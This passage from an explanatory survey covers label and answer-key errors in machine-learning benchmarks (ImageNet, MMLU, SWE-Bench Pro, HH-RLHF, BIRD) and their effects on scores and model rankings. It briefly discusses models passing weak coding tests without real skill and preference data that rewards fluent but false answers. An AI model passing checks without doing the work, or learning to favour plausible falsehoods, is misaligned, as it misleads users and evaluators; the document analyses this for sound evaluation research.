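The old labels were wrong for about 12% of the images, the sum of the last three rows. A third of the images (33.3%) show more than one class, but this share depends heavily on the rule for what to mark. In earlier relabellings, it ranged from 11.0%, in Northcutt and colleagues' audit of ten test sets, to 21.6%.

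On the 48,114 images with at least one valid class, every model scored higher against the new labels, but the gains varied widely. Among general models that handle text and images, GPT-5.4 rose from 72.5% to 77.6% and Qwen3-VL from 71.0% to 77.0%. Models trained on ImageNet's own labels gained at most 1.2 points. The most accurate of them, EVA-02, went from 91.33% to 91.38%. Some of these gains come from more lenient scoring, because any of several classes now counts as correct.

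EVA-02's total rose by only about 24 images under the new labels, even though it gave a valid class on about 1,396 of the 4,150 images (2,763 plus 1,387) whose old labels were wrong. Those answers earned no credit before, so EVA-02 must have lost credit on at least 1,370 other images. The new labels can remove credit only where the old label was wrong, so its reproduction rate, as defined earlier, is at least a third on the 4,150 images. The rate could be as high as two thirds, because the published figures don't show how much EVA-02 gained on images with several valid classes.

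The model seems to have learned some of ImageNet's errors, which the old test counted as correct. Some of the repeated errors may have another cause, because a model can mistake a sidewinder for a horned viper even when its training labels are correct. For GPT-5.4, the same arithmetic doesn't imply a minimum number of repeated errors, because its gain of about 2,450 images is larger than the roughly 1,830 mislabelled images on which it named a valid class.

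### Test sets derived from ImageNet

Many other test sets reuse ImageNet's images or its list of classes. To estimate how many of their labels are wrong, Volkov and colleagues looked only at images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, two models whose mistakes have little in common, gave the same answer. On ImageNet, that answer conflicted with the new labels 4.7% of the time, a rough estimate of how often the two models are wrong together. On Recht and colleagues' test set, it conflicted with the recorded label on 11.2% of 6,801 images. The excess of 6.4 percentage points, or 436 images, is an estimate of how many of those images are mislabelled.

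Across six derived sets, the shared answers conflicted with the labels 1.7 to 5.8 times as often as on ImageNet. On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, the excess was 2,861 of 50,889 images.

Volkov and colleagues call these numbers lower bounds if the models behave consistently across test sets. That assumption is doubtful, because two models may well share more mistakes on drawings than on photographs. The comparison is also uneven, because ImageNet's new labels accept any valid class while the derived sets usually accept only one. The excess therefore probably includes images whose recorded label is correct but incomplete. The estimates are good evidence of a problem, but I would be wary of the exact counts.

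Volkov and colleagues list most of the relabelling's limits. All seven annotators have a European background, and none is a professional expert on the animal species that make up many of the classes. A mistake in a class definition affects every image of that class. The models' suggestions may have biased annotators towards certain labels, which is a milder version of the original problem. The project covers only the validation set, so it gives no error rate for the training labels.

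*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares ReImageNet with ReaL, which gives some idea of how uncertain the error rate is. The comparison leaves out the 2% of images that ReImageNet's annotators had marked as unsure. Of the original labels, 11.1% are wrong according to ReImageNet and 15.7% according to ReaL. The two agree on whether a label is wrong for only 86% of images, so only about 6% of images have a label that is wrong by both. Much of either error rate therefore depends on who did the relabelling and what question they answered.

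### Why "hard" test sets collect label errors

Once most models do well on a test set, researchers often make a harder one by keeping only the images that models get wrong. This filter keeps mislabelled images along with difficult ones, because a correct answer counts as wrong when the label is mistaken.

Guo measured the effect by running public classifiers on ImageNet's validation images. All 66 classifiers trained with ImageNet labels were marked wrong on the same 1,892 images. Of those with a clear result in ReImageNet, 61% were mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. Under ReaL the figures were 69% and 15.7%, so the result holds under either relabelling.

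The reason is easy to see in a formula. Let $\pi$ be the share of wrong labels in the whole set, $f$ the share of all images that pass the filter, and $c$ the share of mislabelled images that pass it. The share of wrong labels among the images that remain is

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}.$$

With $\pi = 11.1\%$, $f = 3.8\%$ and $\theta = 61\%$, the share of mislabelled images that ended up in the "hard" set, $c$, is about 21%. The share for correctly labelled images is under 2%, so a mislabelled image was more than ten times as likely to end up there.

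Stricter filters leave a higher share of wrong labels. When Guo kept only the images that one standard classifier got wrong, a quarter of the set remained, and 28% of those images were mislabelled. Each time a stricter filter halved the number of images, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4. Benchmark builders want correctly labelled images of a single object that none of the models could name, but these made up only 11% of the strictest set. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects.

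If all 66 classifiers disagreed with the recorded label on about 21% of mislabelled images, then at least one gave the recorded wrong label on each of the other 79%, and this filter misses those images. With so many classifiers, some of those matches are probably accidental. But where models have learned a labelling error, their predictions match the wrong label, so the image never enters the "hard" set.

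ImageNet-Hard is a test set built from images that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, could not classify in any of 324 zoomed crops. Its creators removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were still wrong. About half of the images come from ImageNet. Guo looked these up in ReImageNet and found that 32% had no correct label among the accepted answers.

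Correcting those labels raises the models' measured accuracy only slightly. On the images that show at least one ImageNet class, the best model's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%. Many of its predictions had been marked wrongly, but the corrections largely cancelled out. The model gained credit for 26% of its supposed errors and lost credit for 13% of its supposed successes, where it had matched an old label for an object that wasn't in the image.

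ImageNet-A is an exception. Its creators also kept images that a classifier got wrong, but Guo found no sign of extra label errors. One annotator checked 200 of the images without seeing any model's output and judged 10% of the 140 clear cases mislabelled, about the same rate as in ImageNet. The most likely explanation is that people went through the images after the filtering and chose clear pictures of single objects. The evidence is thin because the annotator found the other 60 images unclear. The error rate in the sample would be 7% if all 60 were labelled correctly and 37% if all were mislabelled.

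A test made of images that most classifiers get wrong can still be difficult after images that fail a label check are removed. Guo took 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 for which both relabellings found only the labelled class. Other models scored 22% on all 5,735 images and 44% on the 444.

### Answer keys for language models

Benchmarks for language models usually score answers against a fixed answer key. Models learn mostly from other text, so they have often had no chance to learn the key's mistakes. Whether anyone notices such a mistake then depends on how good the model is.

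Suppose 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, and a model almost never picks the same wrong answer by chance. If the model answers 60% of the questions correctly, it disagrees with the key on about 43% of them, made up of 38% where only the model is wrong and 5% where the key is wrong. The key is wrong in only about one in nine of those disagreements. If the model answers 97% of the questions correctly, it disagrees with the key on about 8%, and the key is wrong in nearly two thirds of those cases.

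Image classifiers show the same pattern. In CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, only 0.8% of the test labels differ from the most common human answer. But Guo found between 13 and 36 images that several of the strongest classifiers got wrong, and about half of them were mislabelled.

Language models are now strong enough for this to work on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tested twelve models from three companies on 5,406 of its questions, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same answer, which differed from the answer key. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the other six remain unresolved. The models were right on 61 of the 63. One of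 the remaining two questions had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different option for the other.

One of these questions asks what happens to American net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the answer key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. That is the textbook answer, because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

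Unanimous disagreement was a reliable sign of a wrong key but missed most of the wrong keys already known. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) had estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors, counting unclear questions as well as wrong answers. It corrected 85 wrong keys among the questions that Yue and Vance used, but the twelve models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of them. Together the two projects found at least 114 wrong keys, or 2.1% of the questions, and a search based on unanimity would have missed 51 of those.

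This method misses a wrong answer key if even one model disagrees with the others, which may happen because the question is hard. MMLU has been public for years, so a model may also have memorised the wrong answer from its training data. In that case, its agreement with the key is not evidence that the key is right.

Agreement among models is also weaker evidence of a wrong label when the models tend to make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. On 134 questions, all the usable answers agreed with each other and contradicted the answer key. But when two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64 to 74% of the time, compared with the 26 to 27% expected if their errors were unrelated. The audit therefore treats the 134 questions only as candidates for review.

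Errors seem to be concentrated in the questions that every model misses, as they are in "hard" images. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models answered medical questions, and another language model then checked the answer keys without seeing the twelve models' answers. It flagged 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve had missed, and 60 of the 445 on which the four leading models disagreed. Removing all 125 raised every model's accuracy by two to three points. The checking model may make some of the same mistakes as the other models, so doctors should review the 65 before anyone treats them as confirmed errors.

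Answer keys written by experts can still contain errors. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, many of which take a specialist hours or days. In May 2026, its maintainer, Epoch AI, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, the corrected version of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The dataset now has 338 problems. Few people could have found these errors by reading the set, and models from a few years ago could not have helped, because when their answers differed from the key, the models would usually have been wrong.

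Disagreements with the key can also come from grading errors. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physicists reviewed cases from several physics benchmarks and sorted them into benchmark errors, model errors and grader errors. In a grader error, the grading process rejects a correct answer, perhaps because the model wrote the formula in an equivalent form. For two of the benchmarks, the physicists repaired faulty questions where they could, for example by adding a missing boundary condition, to keep the difficult physics in the test.

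### When software tests act as the labels

In coding benchmarks such as SWE-Bench Pro, a model receives a description of a change to a real program and has to write the code. Hidden tests then run the program and return pass or fail, and this result is recorded as the answer to whether the code does what the description asks. The original programmers usually wrote the tests to check their own solution, so the tests can reject a different solution that works equally well.

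OpenAI had already found this problem in an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). It audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions. It recommended that developers use SWE-Bench Pro instead.

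In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents then ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 tasks (27.4% of the total) were broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

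Some of the faults lower scores and others raise them. A good model looks worse when tests require details that the description never mentions, or when the description points towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests check too little, so an incomplete solution passes. The engineers found this last fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%, which suggests that it is easier to overlook. The reason may be that people are less likely to investigate a pass than a failure.

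The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must pass at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passes every sound task. It could pass them because the tests are too weak, because it guesses the missing details, or because it has memorised the original code from a public repository. OpenAI does not say how much each contributes, but a pass for any of these reasons is not good evidence of programming skill.

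### Preference labels in both training and testing

Developers also train language models on preference labels, which record which of two responses a human rater thought was better. They often test the models on held-out pairs from the same collection. Errors in these labels are harder to detect than errors in a separate answer key, because the model may have learned the same errors from the training pairs.

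Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection has 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) searched the test pairs for labels that conflicted with those of similar conversations, and flagged 450 pairs. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared each flagged pair with a similar one and confirmed 191 errors. When models from two other companies repeated the comparison, at least two of the three models confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed 38.

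Correcting 142 of the 191 errors meant swapping which response was labelled as better. A model that Song and colleagues had trained on the original, uncorrected training pairs chose the better response in 69% of these 142 cases and repeated the labelling error in the other 31%. Under the original held-out labels, 98 correct choices therefore counted as wrong and 44 wrong choices counted as correct, which lowered the score overall. The model scored 68.45% on the original test set and 69.18% on the repaired one.

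At least some of the repeated errors seem to come from the training labels. When Song and colleagues removed every suspicious pair from the training data, the new model repeated the wrong label in 27% of the 142 cases, a difference of only five pairs from the original model. But they also ran five shorter comparisons, in which every model trained on repaired labels did better on these cases than every model trained on the original labels.

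The audit probably understates how much a shared error can hide, because it looked for labels that clash with those of similar examples. A model tends not to learn such labels, since the similar examples outweigh them. Even on confirmed errors in its own training data, the model's preference matched the recorded one only 41% of the time, against 71% for clean pairs. If raters made the same mistake throughout a group of similar conversations, the audit would find no clash to flag, and the model would probably learn the mistake.

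Song and colleagues found a possible example in HelpSteer2, a different collection in which raters grade single responses. Some responses with top marks contained invented citations or wrong dates, and the researchers suggest that raters may favour fluent, well-formatted text even when it is false. If raters do this regularly when they compare responses, a model trained on their choices will learn the same preference, which will be scored as correct on held-out pairs from the same raters.

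The HH-RLHF test set probably contains more errors than the 191 confirmed. Gemini also flagged 18.4% of the test pairs that Song and colleagues picked at random for comparison, which would be more than 1,500 pairs if that rate held for the whole set. The rate depends heavily on which model judges the pairs, because the three models differed in strictness and all agreed on only 48% of pairs. No human rater has relabelled these pairs, and language models trained on similar data may share preferences.

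## Whether wrong test labels change which model ranks first

A hospital can use held-out scores to estimate how many patients a model will misdiagnose or to choose between two models. The estimate requires an accurate score, but the choice requires only that the better model score higher. Labelling errors that add three points to both scores therefore make the estimate wrong without changing which model ranks first.

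For two classes, the earlier formula for the gap between measured and true accuracy also shows when the order changes. Writing it out for two models and subtracting gives

$$\text{measured lead of A over B} = \text{true lead} + 2\rho\,(r_A - r_B).$$

If two models' predictions match the same share of the wrong test labels, the measured lead of one over the other equals its true lead, however many labels are wrong. Label errors can put the worse model ahead only if its predictions match more of the wrong labels than the better model's do.

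Random errors in test labels don't, on average, change which model ranks first. They shrink its lead to $1-2\rho$ times the true size, where $\rho$ is the fraction of labels that are wrong, so if 10% are wrong, a true lead of 5 points becomes about 4. Something similar holds when developers decide when to stop training a model. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that if errors don't depend on the input and the right label stays the most common one, accuracy on the faulty labels peaks at the same time as true accuracy. The proof is harder to extend to errors that depend on the input.

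### The case for trusting rankings

Moritz Hardt gives the best-known defence of rankings in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He accepts that accuracy figures don't carry over from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar, but argues that the order of the models mostly does. Models that do well on CIFAR-10's tiny images also tend to do well on ImageNet, and ImageNet's ranking carries over to many other datasets.

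ImageNot is a dataset that researchers filled with noisy material from the web and made as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything except size. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that rankings are "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks".

ImageNot is good evidence that one design's advantage over another doesn't depend on clean labels. It is weaker evidence about which design best predicts the correct labels, because both rankings measure agreement with the recorded ones. A design that is better at finding patterns will probably also be better at learning patterns in the labelling errors, and could come first on both datasets for that reason. The researchers also retrained every design on the same data, whereas a hospital usually compares models that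 are already trained and may have learned from different labels.

Hardt himself doubts that the stability of earlier model rankings extends to language models. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what text each model trained on, so a worse model may rank first because it has seen more material like the test. He proposes training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them.

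### One label on more items

A team that can afford 1,500 labels for a two-class test could label 1,500 X-rays once each, or label 500 three times each and take the majority vote. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that, with a large enough budget, single labels are more likely to identify the better of two models. Most benchmark builders would still prefer majority votes.

If all errors are independent and each label is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time. The expected measured lead is $2q-1$ times the true lead, where $q$ is the accuracy of the labels, so voting raises it from 60% of the true lead to 79%, a factor of 1.32. However, for the same number of labels, the voted test has a third as many items, which makes chance variation about 1.73 times as large ($\sqrt{3}$). Three votes never raise the expected lead by a factor of more than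 1.5, so they can't make up for the lost items. For two models that are truly right on 85% and 80% of cases, the better one ranks first about 98% of the time with single labels and about 95% with votes.

The theorem covers only two classes and is proved only for large budgets. Dorner and Hardt conjecture that the result holds for budgets of any size, and a computer search over more than four billion combinations of values supported this. They make exceptions for teams that need a precise score more than a ranking and for tasks where unlabelled items are expensive.

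Its other assumptions matter more here:

- Each item's label is more likely to be right than wrong.
- Labels are at least as accurate where only the better model is right as where only the worse model is right.
- Voting does not improve the labels mainly on the items that favour the better model.

A fixed labelling rule violates the assumption about individual items. When the keyword rule turns "infiltrate" into "pneumonia" for a patient with heart failure, the chance that the label is right is zero, and running the rule three times and taking a majority vote gives the same wrong label.

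The assumption looks safer with human labellers, but partly because Dorner and Hardt define the correct label as whatever most of the annotator pool would say. If most annotators misread a dialect, their misreading becomes the correct label, and the theorem is then about which model reproduces it best. Dorner and Hardt seem aware of this problem, and advise teams to collect several labels for a small sample first, then adjust the instructions and the choice of annotators until the remaining errors are noise rather than bias.

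### Items on which only one model is right

When two models give the same answer on a test item, they get the same score for it whatever the label, so only the items on which they disagree affect the ranking. With two classes, exactly one model is right on each of these items. That model gets the point if the label is correct, and otherwise the other model does.

Let $D_b$ be the share of test items on which only the better model is right, and $q_b$ the accuracy of the labels on those items. Let $D_w$ and $q_w$ be the same quantities for the worse model. The expected measured lead of the better model is

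$$(2q_b - 1)\,D_b - (2q_w - 1)\,D_w,$$

and the better model wins in expectation when this is above zero. Since $D_b$ is larger than $D_w$ by definition, it is enough that $q_b$ is above one half and at least as large as $q_w$.

Wrong test labels can reverse the ranking of two models even when most labels are correct in every group of items. Suppose that, on a two-class test, only the better model is right on 10% of items, where 60% of the labels are correct, and only the worse model is right on another 5%, where 95% are correct. The better model's true lead is 5 points, but its expected measured lead is $(0.6 - 0.4) \times 10 - (0.95 - 0.05) \times 5$, or minus 2.5 points.

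Models A and B, the two pneumonia models that repeat 5% and 95% of the wrong labels, are a more extreme case. This example assumes that their mistakes are independent within the 1,800 correctly labelled items and within the 200 wrongly labelled ones. Among the correctly labelled items, only Model A is right on about 52, and only Model B is right on about another 52. Among the wrongly labelled items, only Model A is right on about 180, and only Model B is right on fewer than one. The label is therefore correct on about 22% of the roughly 233 items where only Model A is right, and on about 99% of those where only Model B is right.

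A therefore scores 9 points behind on the test, although it is truly 9 points ahead. Adding more test items of the same kind makes this worse by removing the small chance that A comes out ahead by luck.

Real models rarely differ this much. On the scanned documents that Larson and Leach relabelled, the old labels raised LayoutLMv3's score by about 1.2 points relative to the word-count classifier's. This can change which model ranks first only if their scores are otherwise that close.

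### Ten audited test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller carried out the first broad study of this question in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They used confident learning, a method that flags items whose label conflicts with a model's predictions, on ten widely used datasets. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged item, or a sample of them for the two largest datasets. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. On average, 51% of the reviewed labels were wrong.

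| Dataset | Contents | Items | Estimated label errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10,000 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small pictures, 10 classes | 10,000 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small pictures, 100 classes | 10,000 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 29,780 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 50,000 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | Doodles from an online game | 50,426,266 | 10.12% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 7,532 | 1.09% |
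| IMDB | Film reviews | 25,000 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 9,996,437 | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 20,371 | 1.35% |

The average is 3.3%, which is a minimum because the workers saw only flagged items. When experts examined 1,000 ImageNet images that the method had not flagged, they found a problem with 16% of the labels. That would put ImageNet's total closer to 20%. But in more than half of these cases, both the recorded label and an alternative applied, and many people would not call such a label wrong.

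Northcutt and colleagues then compared 34 ready-made ImageNet models before and after correcting the labels, and the ranking hardly changed, which supports Hardt's position. We would also expect this from the formula, because only 2.9% of the images they kept had a wrong label with a clear replacement.

On those 1,428 images alone, the models ranked in a very different order. The table shows five of them, including two versions of ResNet-50 from different software libraries.

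| Model | Matches the old label | Matches the corrected label | Rank by old labels | Rank by corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-large | 19.6% | 66.3% | 1 | 29 |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14.9% | 66.8% | 9 | 28 |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 13.5% | 73.7% | 20 | 2 |
| AlexNet | 11.1% | 59.0% | 31 | 34 |
| ResNet-18 | 6.5% | 82.4% | 34 | 1 |

NASNet-large repeated three times as many of the wrong labels as ResNet-18, a much smaller model. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more of the regular patterns in wrong labels. They add that researchers have spent years choosing designs by their scores on the original labels, which would favour designs that reproduce the errors. But they could not separate these two explanations.

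Size is unlikely to explain the result fully. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same design but finished 2nd and 28th, and AlexNet, an early and fairly weak model, came last. How the researchers chose the images may also have influenced the result. They flagged ImageNet labels using a ResNet-50's predictions, and the only correction workers could confirm was the one this procedure suggested. This gave an advantage to models that behave like that ResNet-50. The procedure also tends to miss errors that the ResNet-50 had learned, which are the errors most likely to distort a ranking.

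Northcutt and colleagues tested how much label error it would take to reverse a ranking. They removed correctly labelled images at random, so that images with corrected labels made up a growing share of the test set. They report that ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50 once that share reaches 9%, about six percentage points more than in the original test set.

The 9% figure looks too low. ResNet-18 leads by 8.7 points on the corrected images, so by the paper's formula, the two models would tie when those images make up 9% of the test set only if ResNet-50 led by about 0.9 points on the rest. ResNet-50 usually leads by about six points on ImageNet (roughly 76% to 70%), which would move the tie to around 40%. If so, this ranking is much less sensitive to label errors than the paper's often-quoted warning implies.

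### Rank changes in later relabelling

Later image studies have mostly also found that rankings change less than scores. Guo rescored 103 models on the half of ImageNet-Hard that comes from ImageNet, where about a third of the images had no correct label. The old and new rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.93, so only three or four in every hundred pairs of models changed order. Models in the top ten moved by at most two places.

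Among the ten models that Volkov and colleagues scored on ReImageNet, the comparisons most at risk were between models trained to match images with text and models trained on ImageNet's own labels. In every pair that changed order, a model of the first kind overtook one of the second. EffNetV2 fell from third to fifth, behind two versions of SigLIP2, and DINOv3 fell from fifth to seventh. The top two, EVA-02 and EffNet-L2, kept their places, although the gap between them shrank from 1.5 points to 0.9. Some of the movement may come from the more lenient scoring, but it is also what we would expect if models trained on the old labels repeated more of those labels' errors.

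The strongest evidence against trusting rankings comes from text-to-SQL, the task of turning a plain-English question into a database query. BIRD, a leading text-to-SQL benchmark, runs a system's query and the recorded query on the same database and compares the results. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 52.8% of the questions in an official subset of BIRD's development set. They then drew 100 questions at random from the full development set, corrected the errors in them and retested all 16 open-source systems on the leaderboard.

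Some systems moved as many as nine places. One, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. The ranking on the original version of the 100 questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, but only 0.32 with the ranking on the corrected version.

With only 100 test questions, closely matched systems would change places even if the labels were perfect. But the original version was just as small and still ranked the systems much as the full set did, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The figure of 0.32 is uncertain because, with only 16 systems, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. Some of the corrections also reworded the question or its background notes, which could have helped some systems more than others.

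Researchers also use BIRD's development set to analyse their systems' mistakes, so they may have tuned some systems to match its errors. Those systems would then reproduce its wrong labels more often than others, which is the kind of difference that reverses rankings, but Jin and colleagues did not test for this.

Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, used several language models to search the whole development set for errors and estimated that about 37% of the recorded queries are wrong. When they perturbed the results to reflect that error rate, two systems had to differ by more than 5.09 points for one to be reliably better. The leading systems are only 1 to 3 points apart, and the top system could not be distinguished from the next 20.

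BIRD also has a hidden test set, on which models rank similarly. Zhou and colleagues compared the two rankings and concluded that the hidden set may contain the same kinds of error. The rankings could also agree because the best systems really are the best. Testing on a second dataset labeled by the same process can't show which explanation is right, and this is a general weakness of arguments from replication.

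### When a ranking is safe

With a label error rate of $\rho$, each model's measured accuracy can differ from its true accuracy by at most $\rho$, so a model with a measured lead of more than $2\rho$ would still rank first if the labels were correct. ImageNet's label error rate is about 12%, so the lead would have to exceed 24 points, and competing models are almost never that far apart.

Correcting the test labels is fairly unlikely to reverse a smaller lead if the models repeat similar shares of the errors. Similar shares are most plausible when developers trained the models in similar ways on the same labels, as with most of the ImageNet models that Northcutt et al. and Guo compared. They are least plausible when only one model learned from the faulty labels, or when one corrects for the bias in the test labels. Among the fairness methods that Legast et al. tested on student records, for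 example, those that scored best against the original labels scored poorly against the biased ones.

A team that only needs to choose between two models can also check only the items on which the models disagree. Models A and B disagree on about 286 of the 2,000 X-rays, and the recorded label is wrong on about 180 of those. Independent readings of even a few dozen of the 286, chosen at random, would therefore probably show that the held-out test had ranked the wrong model first.

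## Checks that reuse the dataset: sampling, agreement and automatic flagging

A team has to examine the labels themselves to find out how far off a score is or which labels need repair. It can do much of this with the dataset it already has, by relabelling a random sample, comparing different raters' labels, or using software to flag suspicious ones. These checks take fairly little effort, but all of them can miss an error that the people or models doing the checking share with whoever made the labels.

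### Relabelling a random sample

Suppose the hospital draws 400 of its 2,000 test X-rays at random and asks a radiologist to relabel them. The radiologist sees neither the recorded label nor the model's output, because people tend to accept a plausible suggestion, as ImageNet's workers did with similar-looking snakes. The hospital then compares the new labels with the old ones.

If 20 of the 400 differ, the estimated label error rate is 5%. The margin of error is

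$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{400}} \approx 0.021,$$

or about 2 points, so the true rate probably lies between 3% and 7%. Halving the margin would take about four times as many X-rays.

The hospital can also use the same sample to estimate how far off the model's score is. Suppose the model repeated the old label on 15 of the 20 X-rays and gave the new one on the other 5. Its measured accuracy on the sample is too high by 10 items in 400, or 2.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points either way. The hospital can conclude that the score is probably inflated, but not by how much.

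A random sample is useful because every kind of error turns up in proportion to its frequency, including errors nobody suspected, but it is weak on rare groups. If a fault affects all 40 test patients with an uncommon condition, the sample will contain about eight of them, too few to stand out unless someone is looking for that condition. A team worried about a particular group can sample it more heavily and then weight the results to match the full dataset.

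The reviewer's own mistakes also affect the result. If 5% of the recorded labels are wrong and the radiologist independently mislabels 3% of X-rays, the two will differ on about 7.7%. A second radiologist can settle the differences, preferably without knowing which label is the old one. But if the reviewer makes the same mistake as the original labeller, the labels will agree and the error will go undetected. The margin of 2 points covers only sampling error. For example, two relabellings of ImageNet gave error rates of 11.1% and 15.7%, and with about 50,000 images, almost none of that gap is due to sampling.

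### Why reviewing only the model's mistakes is misleading

Checking only the items where the model and the label disagree saves effort, but it misses any wrong label that the model repeats. The table shows what would happen if reviewers used this method with Models A and B, which repeat 5% and 95% of the 200 wrong test labels, and corrected every wrong label they found.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
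| X-rays to review | 244 | 64 |
| Wrong labels found | 190 | 10 |
| Measured accuracy before correction | 87.8% | 96.8% |
| Measured accuracy after correction | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| True accuracy | 96.8% | 87.8% |

After the correction the two models tie, although their true accuracies are 9 points apart. With two classes, a model that disagrees with a wrong label must be right, so correcting the label turns a counted mistake into a correct answer. When the model repeats a wrong label, the label is never reviewed and the model's answer still counts as correct. The corrected score therefore reflects only the model's mistakes on correctly labelled X-rays, and both models make 54 of those.

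OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only problems that models often failed, so it could find tests that reject working code but was poorly suited to finding tests that accept broken code.

### Agreement between raters

Many datasets come with a figure for how well the raters agreed, often **Cohen's kappa**. Suppose two radiologists each read the same 200 X-rays.

| | Second reader: pneumonia | Second reader: none | Total |
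|---|---|---|---|
| First reader: pneumonia | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First reader: none | 10 | 160 | 170 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

They agree on 180 of the 200, or 90%. But both answer "none" 85% of the time, so they would often agree even if they never looked at the images. The agreement expected by chance is $0.15^2 + 0.85^2 = 74.5\%$. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the readers achieved:

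$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}} = \frac{0.90 - 0.745}{1 - 0.745} \approx 0.61.$$

If half the X-rays had shown pneumonia, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8. *Are Ground Truth Labels Reproducible?* (Wong, Paritosh and Bollacker, 2022) cites recommended minimums of 0.6 for medical research and 0.67 for computational linguistics.

A low kappa is good evidence of a problem, such as careless raters, vague instructions or images that don't contain the answer. But a high kappa is much weaker evidence that the labels are right, because kappa only measures how far the raters agree with each other. It would still be 0.61 if all 20 patients whom both readers marked "pneumonia" actually had heart failure. In the audit of MIMIC-CXR labels, two labelling programs agreed perfectly on enlarged hearts while missing nearly all of them.

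### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

A majority vote gives every rater equal weight, though some are better than others. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating each rater's accuracy when nobody knows the right answers. It works roughly as follows:

1. Take the majority vote on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each rater with the provisional answers, and record how often the rater gives each label when the provisional answer is "pneumonia" and when it is "none".
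3. Recalculate the probability of each answer for each item, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

This may look circular, but the pattern of agreement does contain information about accuracy. Take the simplest case, with two classes and raters who make independent mistakes and are equally accurate on both classes. If raters $i$ and $j$ have accuracies $p_i$ and $p_j$, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

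$$2\,P(\text{agree}) - 1 = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1).$$

Three raters form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies. If the first and second agree on 74% of items, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, then accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% fit. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% fit equally well, because swapping right and wrong throughout leaves every agreement rate unchanged, so the method has to assume that raters are usually right.

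It also assumes that mistakes are independent once the true answer is fixed, and shared training breaks this assumption. Suppose three radiologists all learned to call a certain kind of shadow pneumonia, a rule that gives the wrong answer for 10% of patients. Each also departs from the rule at random 5% of the time. The method will estimate that each of them is 95% accurate, when their true accuracy is 86%. A fourth radiologist who is always right will match the rule on only 90% of patients, so the method will give this radiologist the lowest estimated accuracy of the four.

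More elaborate ways of combining votes do not reliably help either. Wong and colleagues cite two comparisons, one of seven methods and one of seventeen, in which no method was consistently best.

### Repeating a relabelling

A sound relabelling study should produce similar verdicts when a second team follows the same procedure. Northcutt and colleagues had five crowd workers review each label that software had flagged in ten well-known test sets. To check their results, Wong and colleagues repeated the review for nine of the ten test sets with new workers, using the same task templates, selection rules and pay. They then compared the two groups' majority votes on whether each recorded label was correct.

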